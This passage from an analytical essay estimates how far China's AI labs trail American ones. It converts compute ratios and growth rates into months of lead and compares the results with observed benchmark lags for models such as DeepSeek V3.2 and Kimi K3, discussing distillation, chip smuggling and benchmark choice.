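If the follower uses its compute more efficiently than the leader, A is below 1 and ln A is negative, so the lag is shorter than the effective formula gives. DeepSeek is the usual example. Its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed comparably or worse. But the Llama model seems to have been inefficient for its size, and Meta was not the leader.

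DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is a better comparison. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and speculatively puts o1's at ten times as much. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1 and nearly matched it on some benchmarks. A four-month lag at a tenfold compute ratio implies an A of about 0.25, so DeepSeek would have been four times as efficient as OpenAI.

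Sources disagree about whether this reflects better engineering. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese models are no more compute-efficient than American ones and attributes most claims otherwise to faulty accounting of chips. Epoch AI concedes that scarce compute may push labs toward riskier ideas that save a lot of it, but doubts that these labs innovate faster overall, because richer rivals can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

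Distillation is a more convincing explanation, because it helps followers much more than leaders. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of data from Anthropic's Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. The size of the benefit is less clear. Epoch AI found several-fold savings on a science benchmark and savings of several orders of magnitude on a math benchmark. On broader sets of tests, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of its methods.

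Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If distillation makes the follower three times as efficient and the two sides' algorithms are otherwise equal, A is one-third and the lag is 5.3 months. Distillation can bring the lag close to zero but can't put the follower ahead, because it doesn't raise the highest capability anyone has reached.

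The benefit may also be narrower than benchmark scores suggest. R1 scored 79.8% on a math competition, while models distilled from it scored 72.6% at 32 billion parameters and 28.9% at 1.5 billion. Distilled models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge, so a value of A from a math benchmark would make the follower look better than it is.

How long a follower's efficiency lasts depends partly on where it came from. Osmonbekov (September 2026) reported in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts saw other explanations for their progress too. A leader can raise A again by restricting access to its models or keeping its best ones private, but it can't take back methods that the follower has learned or invented.

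### The case for each denominator

Raw growth is better for questions about inputs. An official who wants to know how far export controls have set back another country's training runs needs only R and g, and researchers can estimate both from chips, training times and budgets. The answer doesn't depend on a, for which published estimates range from about 2 to 20, or on A, which hardly anyone has measured. Raw growth also gives the capability lag if each developer's efficiency depends on its own compute in the way described above, or if the follower's algorithms are as old as its compute level.

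Effective growth is the better choice for questions about capability if the two sides share their algorithms. A follower that reads the same papers, hires from the same companies and studies the leader's models doesn't have to repeat years of research. Dividing by g alone would treat the follower as if it had to, and would overstate the lag by seven months in the running example. Anyone doing the calculation should state that A is 1, because the answer depends on it.

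For a follower that distills the leader's models, an A close to 1 may be about right even if the algorithms are not fully shared. Suppose such a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and so gets 2.2 times less benefit from the Transformer. Other improvements reach it six months late, which reduces its efficiency by another factor of 1.3, and distillation makes it three times as efficient. A is then 2.2 × 1.3 / 3, or just under 1, and the lag is about ten months. These inputs are rough, and the factors nearly cancel only by coincidence. If the leader stopped the distillation, the same calculation would give a lag of 15 months.

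## How far the estimate moves when the inputs change

Published estimates of R, g and a differ widely, but the conversion uses only their logarithms, so a large error in an input often causes a much smaller one in the lead. Let G be the growth factor in the denominator, either g for raw growth or g × a for effective growth. For small errors,

proportional change in T ≈ (proportional error in R) / ln R

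proportional change in T ≈ −(proportional error in G) / ln G

Both rules hold because raising any number by 10% adds about 0.1 to its natural logarithm. With R = 10 and g = 5, the lead is 17 months. A ratio that is 10% too high makes the lead 4.3% too long (10% / 2.303), or about three weeks. A growth factor that is 10% too high makes it 6.2% too short (10% / 1.609), or about a month.

A given percentage error in the growth factor G shifts the estimated lead by T times as much as the same percentage error in the compute ratio R, where T = ln R / ln G is the lead in years. An error in G therefore shifts the estimate twice as much as an error in R if the lead is two years, and half as much if it is six months.

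### Errors in the ratio

Doubling the compute ratio lengthens the estimated lead by the time the leader's compute takes to double, which is 5.2 months at fivefold annual growth. If an analyst puts the ratio at 20 when it is really 10, the lead comes out 5.2 months, or 30%, too long.

The estimated lead is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, so disagreements about the ratio between the United States and China matter less than they seem to. Parrack puts the ratio at nine, and Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution, puts it at seven. Parrack's ratio is 29% higher, but the lead it implies is only 13% longer, whatever growth rate is applied to both.

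An error in the compute ratio changes the lead by a larger percentage when the ratio is close to 1. If compute grows fivefold a year, a ratio of 1.2 gives a lead of 1.4 months and a ratio of 1.5 gives 3.0 months, so a 25% error more than doubles the lead. The error is still small in months, but it could change the conclusion about whether one side is meaningfully ahead.

### Leads for a range of ratios and growth rates

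The leads in this table are in months.

| Annual growth | What it stands for | R = 2 | R = 5 | R = 10 | R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 9.1 | 21.1 | 30.2 | 51.2 |
| 4 | Training compute, low estimate | 6.0 | 13.9 | 19.9 | 33.9 |
| 5 | Training compute, central estimate | 5.2 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 29.2 |
| 12 | Effective compute: 4 × 3 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 11.1 | 18.9 |
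| 15 | Effective compute: 5 × 3 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 17.3 |
| 50 | Effective compute: 5 × 10 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 12.0 |
| 300 | Training compute and catch-up progress: 5 × 60 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 8.2 |

The rates for chips and training compute come from Epoch AI. The tenfold algorithmic progress in the row for 50 is Anson Ho's best guess. The rows for effective compute assume that the follower's algorithms are as good as the leader's.

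*From AGI to ASI*, a paper from June 2026, conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the lead in years is the base-10 logarithm of the compute ratio, so a tenfold ratio gives a lead of one year.

The 60 in the last row is the upper figure from Scher's analysis of catch-up progress, published as MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Because of this, the last row shows how soon the follower can reach the leader's present level, not how long ago the leader was at the follower's. If both sides have equally good algorithms today, the follower needs R times its present compute to match the leader's present model. Its compute grows fivefold a year while the requirement falls 60-fold, so it gets there after T years, where

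(5 × 60)<sup>T</sup> = R

With a tenfold compute ratio, the follower reaches the leader's present level in 4.8 months. Scher's lower figure of 16-fold a year raises this to 6.3 months. In their benchmark study, Ho and colleagues also looked directly for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. They found a median reduction of about tenfold a year, which gives 7.1 months. A follower could therefore be ten months behind and still reach the leader's present level in five to seven months. These shorter times require that the follower can use whatever reduces the compute needed to catch up, such as the leader's answers as training data.

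The two rates are easy to confuse because publications sometimes quote them together. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, citing Ho and colleagues' study of pre-training, Anson Ho's essay and Scher. Catch-up progress is relevant to the paper's subject, which is how quickly dangerous models could become trainable on small, unmonitored clusters. Putting the whole range into the conversion would give 4.8 to 10.2 months for a tenfold ratio, but the two ends would measure different things.

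### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one part of the running example. The first two use raw growth, and the other four vary a while keeping R at 10 and g at 5.

| What changes | Range | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 6 to 18 | 13.4 to 21.6 |
| Growth in training compute | 4 to 6 | 19.9 to 15.4 |
| Adding algorithmic progress | none to 3 | 17.2 to 10.2 |
| Algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues' original interval | 1.8 to 5.3 | 12.5 to 8.4 |
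| The same, with updated data | 1.5 to 64 | 13.7 to 4.8 |
| Algorithmic progress, Anson Ho's guess | 2 to 50 | 12.0 to 5.0 |

The range for the ratio is Pilz and Khan's 80% interval for the average of the top five developers, and the range for growth is Epoch AI's 90% interval. Combining the ratio with the growth of training runs assumes that both sides put the same share of their compute into their largest run.

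Lowering the growth rate g changes the estimate more than raising it by the same amount. For a tenfold compute ratio, lowering g from 5 to 4 adds 2.8 months, while raising it to 6 removes only 1.7. The difference becomes large when growth might be very slow, a possibility that is harder to rule out with data from a short period. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the part of that period after February 2022, the estimate is similar, at 4.4-fold, but the interval is 1.5 to 11.8, which would convert a tenfold ratio to anything from 11 to 68 months. That range is too wide to be useful, but the more precise long-run rate may be out of date.

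The wide range of published estimates of algorithmic progress changes the estimated lead by only a factor of about four. In Anson Ho's Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the error bars across all the estimates of pre-training progress run from about 1.1- to 300-fold a year. For a tenfold compute ratio, those extremes give leads of 16 and 4 months, respectively.

Including algorithmic progress changes the estimate more than tripling its rate does. Assuming threefold progress a year instead of none shortens the lead by 7.0 months, to 10.2 months. Raising the rate to ninefold would shorten it by another 2.9 months, to 7.3. The extra factor of three might come from post-training, which Anthropic has informally estimated at threefold a year without explaining the estimate.

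The choice of statistical model affects the range more than the central estimate. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions of their scaling law that made the best predictions, the median halving time was 7.8 months instead of 8.4, but the 95% interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months. For a tenfold compute ratio, the central estimate of the lead falls only from 10.6 months to 10.3, while its range doubles in width, from 8.0–12.6 months to 3.9–13.3.

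### Combining the extremes

The shortest lead, 6.2 months, comes from a ratio of 6 with sixfold growth in compute and 5.3-fold algorithmic progress. The longest, 25.0 months, comes from a ratio of 18 with fourfold growth in compute alone. A cautious analyst might therefore report a range of about 6 to 25 months, but this range is not a confidence interval.

One reason is that the ratio has an 80% interval, compute growth a 90% interval and algorithmic progress a 95% interval. Another is that all three inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If their errors were independent, the chance of a ratio below 6, compute growth above 6 and algorithmic progress above 5.3 would be 10% × 5% × 2.5%, or one in 8,000.

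But the errors in g and a are probably not independent. Gundlach and colleagues argue that growing compute may itself cause much of the measured algorithmic progress, in which case a higher g would bring a higher a. Suppose that a is 3 when g is 5 and varies as a power of g, while both sides still have equally good algorithms. Varying g from 4 to 6 then gives leads of 11.8 to 9.2 months, compared with 11.1 to 9.6 if a stays at 3. Because the errors reinforce each other, an analyst who assumes they are independent will report too narrow a range.

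The span also mixes two denominators, since its lower end uses effective growth and its upper end uses raw growth. The same extremes give 12 to 25 months with raw growth alone, and about 6 to 17.5 months with effective growth and shared algorithms. These two ranges measure different lags, so they can't be combined by assigning a probability to each.

A rough calculation, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, gives an 80% range for the running example of about 13 to 22 months with raw growth and 7.5 to 13 months with effective growth. Uncertainty in the ratio contributes the most to the width of both ranges. With exact growth rates, the effective-growth range would still be 8 to 13 months, while with an exact ratio it would be 9 to 12. The logarithm reduces the effect of errors in the ratio, but this ratio is uncertain by a factor of three, so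 better counts of developers' compute would still help more than better estimates of g and a.

### Uncertainty that measurement cannot remove

Suppose every developer published its training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and the figures exactly matched the running example, with both sides equally efficient. The leader would have reached the follower's current compute 17.2 months ago and the follower's current model quality 10.2 months ago. Both figures would be correct, and more data would not make either one the right measure of the lead. Their average, about 14 months, would measure neither the lead in compute nor the lead in model quality.

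By contrast, researchers could measure the follower's access to algorithms, which would improve the estimate of the capability lag. If the follower's methods turned out to be six months old, the capability lag would rise from 10.2 months to 12.6, but the input lag would still be 17.2 months.

Estimates of a also differ partly because they count different things. The estimate of 2.8-fold a year from Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, while Anson Ho's tenfold guess includes post-training. For a tenfold compute ratio, the first gives a lead of 10.4 months and the second 7.1. Some of that gap reflects poor data, but some would remain even with perfect data, because pre-training and the whole training process could improve at different rates.

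The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review prepared for governments, gives fivefold yearly growth in training compute and a two- to sixfold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency. With these figures, a tenfold compute ratio converts to between 8.1 and 12.0 months if both sides have the same algorithms. The range reflects only the uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency. The follower's lag in compute alone, calculated from the fivefold growth, is 17.2 months, well above that range.

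### How to report a lead

Anyone who converts a compute ratio into months should state four things:

- the ratio, including whose compute it compares and at what date;
- the growth series, such as training runs or chip stocks, and its annual rate;
- the assumption about algorithms, or that the lead is in compute only;
- a range, and which inputs it varies.

Whole months are precise enough, because the inputs are too uncertain to support decimals. The decimals in the tables are useful for checking the arithmetic.

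Parrack's "multiyear lead on compute" would then read: "In late 2026 the United States has about nine times China's total AI compute. If chip stocks grow 2.6-fold a year, its lead in chips, as distinct from models, is about 28 months, or 24 to 30 months if the compute ratio is between 7 and 11."

For the running example, a report could read: "The leader has ten times the follower's training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the leader is about 17 months ahead in compute (range 13 to 22). If both sides also have the same algorithms, and these improve threefold a year, the leader is about ten months ahead in capability (range 7.5 to 13). Both ranges allow for errors in the ratio and the growth rates, but not for a difference in algorithms."

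## Calculated leads compared with observed lags

The capability lag can also be measured without compute figures, by checking how long ago an American model first beat the best Chinese score to date. Epoch AI did this on its Capabilities Index for each day from 2023 to December 2025, counting an American model as ahead only if it led by more than one point. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14.

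DeepSeek's V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scored 144.6. The first American model to beat that by more than a point was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and came out on April 16, so DeepSeek was 7.5 months behind. An experimental version of V3.2 with almost the same score had come out in late September, when the lag was 5.5 months. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so a lag measured on a release day tends to be lower than a daily average.

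The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. GPT-4 was unusual among American models too, as Epoch AI found that it led the index for about a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. The seven-month average therefore includes a long early lag that may be a poor guide to the gap today.

Small changes in the scores can also change the lag a lot. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new results come in, and in a later table V3.2 scores 146.5 and o3 scores 147.3. The two models now count as equal, so the lag runs from the next clearly better American model, which came no later than GPT-5 in August 2025. DeepSeek's lag at V3.2's release could therefore be as short as 3.8 months.

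That later table comes from a comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. It is a reasonable update on China because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Since January 2026, the best open models have been four months and eight points behind on average. Epoch AI puts the frontier's rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year, a rate at which eight points would take almost seven months. The two averages can differ because the frontier rises in jumps, and a single release can open a large gap in points before the lag in months has grown.

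### Readings from late 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and analysts immediately disagreed about how far behind it was. Much of the disagreement came from using different tests.

| Test | Lag of Kimi K3 at release |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
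| Cyber capabilities | about 6 months |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | more than 7 months |

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives the lag on each of the two indexes as a range, with one end measured against the nearest American model below K3 and the other against the nearest one above it. Fitting a smooth trend to each country's models instead gives 2.9 months on the first index and 6.1 on the second. Epoch AI had not yet published an index score for K3, so scaling01 calculated one from the available benchmark results, getting 155.5 with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. The math figure is a lower limit because K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

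*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models, gives no lag in months. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a test of exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, those American models achieved full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and K3 in none. Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), interpreted the assessment as showing a lag of about six months in cyber capabilities and put China six to eight months behind overall.

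Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. A commenter on Abu Baker's post put it six months behind GPT-5.5 Pro, based on Kimi's score of 162 on Epoch AI's graph. Epoch AI's earlier table gives GPT-5.5 Pro 159.35, but it uses a different version of the index, so comparing the two scores would wrongly put Kimi ahead. The six-month lag depends on the commenter's reading of the newer version. The commenter also pointed out that the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario had the best Chinese developer about six months behind in mid-2026, which is close to what happened.

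K3.1 Pro did better on the Artificial Analysis index. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released the month before. This doesn't show that the lag is one month, because an older American model may already have scored higher than both.

### Wang's two figures

Dan Wang's article for the Hoover Institution gives both a compute ratio and a lag. The sevenfold ratio converts to a lead of 14.5 months if raw compute grows fivefold a year, or 8.6 months if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Wang puts the lag at six to nine months, which fits only the effective rate.

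This is weak support for the effective rate, because the sevenfold ratio compares national compute capacity, while the lag is between individual laboratories. The matching growth rate is that of national chip stocks, 2.6-fold a year, which converts the sevenfold ratio to 24 months. For a lag between laboratories, Parrack's ratio of about 3.5 is more suitable, and it converts to 9.3 months at the raw rate and 5.6 at the effective rate. Both are just outside Wang's range, on opposite sides, so the effective rate fits the observed lag well only when combined with the national ratio.

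### Running the formula backwards

An observed lag of T years and a compute ratio of R together imply that compute grows by a factor of R<sup>1/T</sup> a year. For a lag of seven months, this is about 52-fold a year if the ratio is 10 and 8.6-fold if it is 3.5. The table repeats this calculation for the shortest and longest lags in Epoch AI's data.

| Compute ratio | Implied growth, 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 14-month lag |
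|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 16× a year | 4.8× | 2.2× |
| 3.5 | 43× | 8.6× | 2.9× |
| 5 | 125× | 16× | 4.0× |
| 10 | 1,000× | 52× | 7.2× |

In the seven-month column, each disputed growth rate has a compute ratio that would explain the lag, so the lag alone can't show which rate is right. Raw growth requires a ratio of about 2.6, and fifteenfold effective growth requires 4.9. Anson Ho's guess of tenfold algorithmic progress makes effective growth 50-fold, which requires a ratio of almost exactly ten.

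These calculations also assume that both sides have equally efficient algorithms. If the algorithms differ, A (the leader's algorithmic efficiency divided by the follower's) is another unknown. A tenfold compute ratio, fifteenfold growth and a seven-month lag are consistent if A is 0.49, meaning the follower gets about twice as much out of each unit of compute as the leader.

Observing how the lag responds to a change in the compute ratio would be more informative than measuring the lag again. If the ratio doubled and A stayed the same, the lag should eventually lengthen by 5.2 months at fivefold annual growth, 3.1 months at fifteenfold and 2.1 months at 50-fold. Export controls could in principle provide such a test, but they also change A, since a follower with fewer chips has more reason to copy.

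### DeepSeek and OpenAI

The formula is least accurate for DeepSeek. Pilz and Khan's 51-fold ratio converts to a lead of 29 months using the growth rate of raw compute, or 17 months using that of effective compute. DeepSeek's measured lag in late 2025 was 5.5 to 7.5 months, or less with the later scores. A 51-fold ratio would convert to 7.5 months only if effective compute grew 540-fold a year.

Part of the mismatch arises because the ratio and the lag cover different dates. The 51-fold ratio describes the two companies' total compute in late 2026, while DeepSeek trained the models behind the measured lag in 2025 or earlier. A company's current compute will affect its future models, but it is weak evidence of how much compute the company used for a model it has already released.

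Comparing the training runs is fairer. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 took 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. These estimates reduce the ratio from 51 to 16 and the calculated lead to 20 months at raw growth or 12 at effective growth. Both leads are well above the measured lag of 7.5 months. With fifteenfold annual growth, that lag implies that DeepSeek used its compute about three times as efficiently as OpenAI.

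Raw compute gives an even worse estimate when checked against the dates of actual models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, five times as much as V3.2 took in 2025. DeepSeek was therefore more than 32 months behind in training compute. The formula's 20 months was too low because OpenAI's training runs did not grow fivefold a year. If the estimates are right, GPT-5 took only about three times as much compute as GPT-4, or 1.6-fold growth a year. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is close to the usual trend, but it scored lower than GPT-5.

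DeepSeek V3.2 scores about 19 points higher than GPT-4 on the Capabilities Index, despite using a fifth of the compute. DeepSeek's methods were clearly much newer than its compute level would suggest, so the raw formula can't estimate the capability lag well for this pair. The effective formula comes closer, but to match the lag it still needs a factor that makes the follower more efficient than the leader.

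### Why the observed lags are so short

American officials and companies mention distillation more than any other explanation. McGuire describes campaigns that send a model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries. He notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and writes like Claude. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's output, though some of that output may have come from ordinary web pages. It doesn't show how much the output improved K3.

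Moonshot disputes that copying was decisive. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the company attributes K3's improvement to its own work on the optimizer and the network design. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved further after Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation, which is evidence against the view that Chinese progress consists entirely of copying. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, according to Franzen, so it inherits whatever K3 learned from American models. A Chinese model trained from scratch after the new defenses were in place would be a better test.

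Distillation might also explain why the lag varies between subjects, a possibility The Decoder raised about K3's weak cyber results. The public versions of American models have safeguards that limit help with hacking, so a company that queries them gets fewer useful examples of hacking. Alternatively, Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber tasks.

If distillation were the only reason A is 0.49 in the running example, stopping it would lengthen the lag from seven months to ten. Anthropic's estimate of 12 to 24 months also assumes tighter chip controls. With a tenfold compute ratio and fifteenfold growth, a 12-month lead requires the follower's algorithms to be 1.5 times less efficient than the leader's, which is plausible. A 24-month lead requires them to be over 22 times less efficient, unless the compute ratio also rises substantially.

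Published methods and researchers who change employers have a similar effect, but they can only lower A to about 1. For a tenfold ratio, this gives a lag of ten months, so sharing explains much, but not all, of the gap between the raw figure of 17 months and the observed seven months.

The ratios may also undercount Chinese companies' compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute. Leaving these chips out would make a ratio 1.5 times its true value and add three months to the calculated lead at fivefold annual growth, or about 1.5 to six months across the 90% range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports a later total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia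 chips.

Some of this hardware has probably gone into the leading models. The White House said that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, which a count of chips inside China would miss. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* provides independent technical evidence. The analysis reconstructed traces of the starting values in published models and searched for the hardware that would produce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies matched Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. The match shows that the developers created the starting values on Blackwell chips, and makes it likely, but not certain, that they also trained the models on them.

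Another possible explanation for short leads, proposed by the AI Futures Project, is the concentration of compute. This fits ByteDance, whose fivefold compute deficit to OpenAI converts to 7.1 months at fifteenfold annual growth, which matches the historical average lag. But it does not explain DeepSeek, which has far less compute but was not much further behind.

Two Chinese models released five days apart suggest that extra compute sometimes makes little difference. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came out on September 24, 2025, and was trained with an estimated 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek's experimental V3.2 came out on September 29 and used a quarter as much. At fifteenfold annual growth, Alibaba should have been six months ahead, but the two models scored within a point of each other. The comparison is imperfect because the compute estimate for Qwen3-Max is speculative, the uncertainty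 interval for its score is 13 points wide, and Epoch AI tested a version of it that doesn't reason at length.

Finally, benchmark scores may make followers look closer to the leader than they are. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested long documents, cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. Companies can train specifically for well-known public tests, and Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its index to agent tasks and short coding problems. K3's lag was shortest on that index and longest on the hard math problems, as we would expect if tuning played a part, but a real strength in coding would produce much the same pattern.

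### Reasons the true lag may be longer

Published scores are dated from a model's release, but developers often have the model earlier. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The model scored about 161 by scaling01's estimate, far above K3, which came out five months later.

People often overestimate how much models like this affect the backward-looking lag. K3's lag depends on when American companies first had a model at K3's level, so a much stronger model that they kept private doesn't change it. The relevant delay is how long they held back the earlier models that first reached that level. If American companies typically wait six weeks to release a finished model and Chinese companies wait two, dating the models from completion would add a month to the lag. Scaling01 suggests a similar figure, arguing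 that American laboratories do more safety testing.

Private models matter much more for the forward-looking gap. If past trends continue, Chinese models as a whole will reach Mythos Preview's score 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, according to Scaling01's trend, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. That is about twice K3's backward-looking lag on the same index.

Benchmarks also leave out many kinds of work, and two models with the same score can differ in how much compute they use per answer. scaling01 judges that K3 reasons less efficiently than its American rivals. A country that needs twice the compute for the same work can run only half as many copies on the same chips. Comparing scores will miss this disadvantage, which the formula doesn't count as a lag in capability.

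### Is the gap closing or widening?

After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, some analysts concluded that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought the model had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. Stanford's annual AI Index had already found in April that China had "nearly erased" the American lead (Rogelberg, 2026, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*), but that finding concerned the difference in scores. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the British government's AISI tested the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks of four difficulty levels and in simulated networks, and that the gap to closed models had shrunk during the year.

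The opposite view gained ground in August and September, when American companies released one flagship model after another and Chinese companies released mostly small, fast ones. 佘 writes that many observers took this as proof that the new defenses against distillation were working. K3.1 Pro then scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*), placing fourth in the world. Artificial Analysis expected the model to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to three.

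The gap had widened again by December 4, when EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index. Unless Artificial Analysis had changed its scoring, newer American models had restored almost the whole gap in six weeks. A backward-looking lag could have grown by at most six weeks in that time.

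People who cite points and people who cite months can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same releases. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a constant six-month lag is a gap of seven points. If the frontier sped up to 25 points a year, the rate scaling01 calculates for Anthropic alone, the same lag would be a gap of 12.5 points. Conclusions also depend on the choice of index. In scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch AI's.

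On Epoch AI's index, the lag in months has probably shrunk since the GPT-4 period but shows no clear direction within 2026. Open models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of the year, K3 by about five months in July, and K3.1 Pro by about six in October. These figures come from different methods and versions of the index, so a rise of a month or two between them doesn't establish a trend.

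Wang says the difference in compute is still widening. If so, the formula predicts that the lag will grow by about three months for every doubling of the ratio, at fifteenfold annual growth. The models released so far can't show whether the lag will grow, because K3.1 Pro builds on a model that Moonshot had finished by July with the chips it had then.
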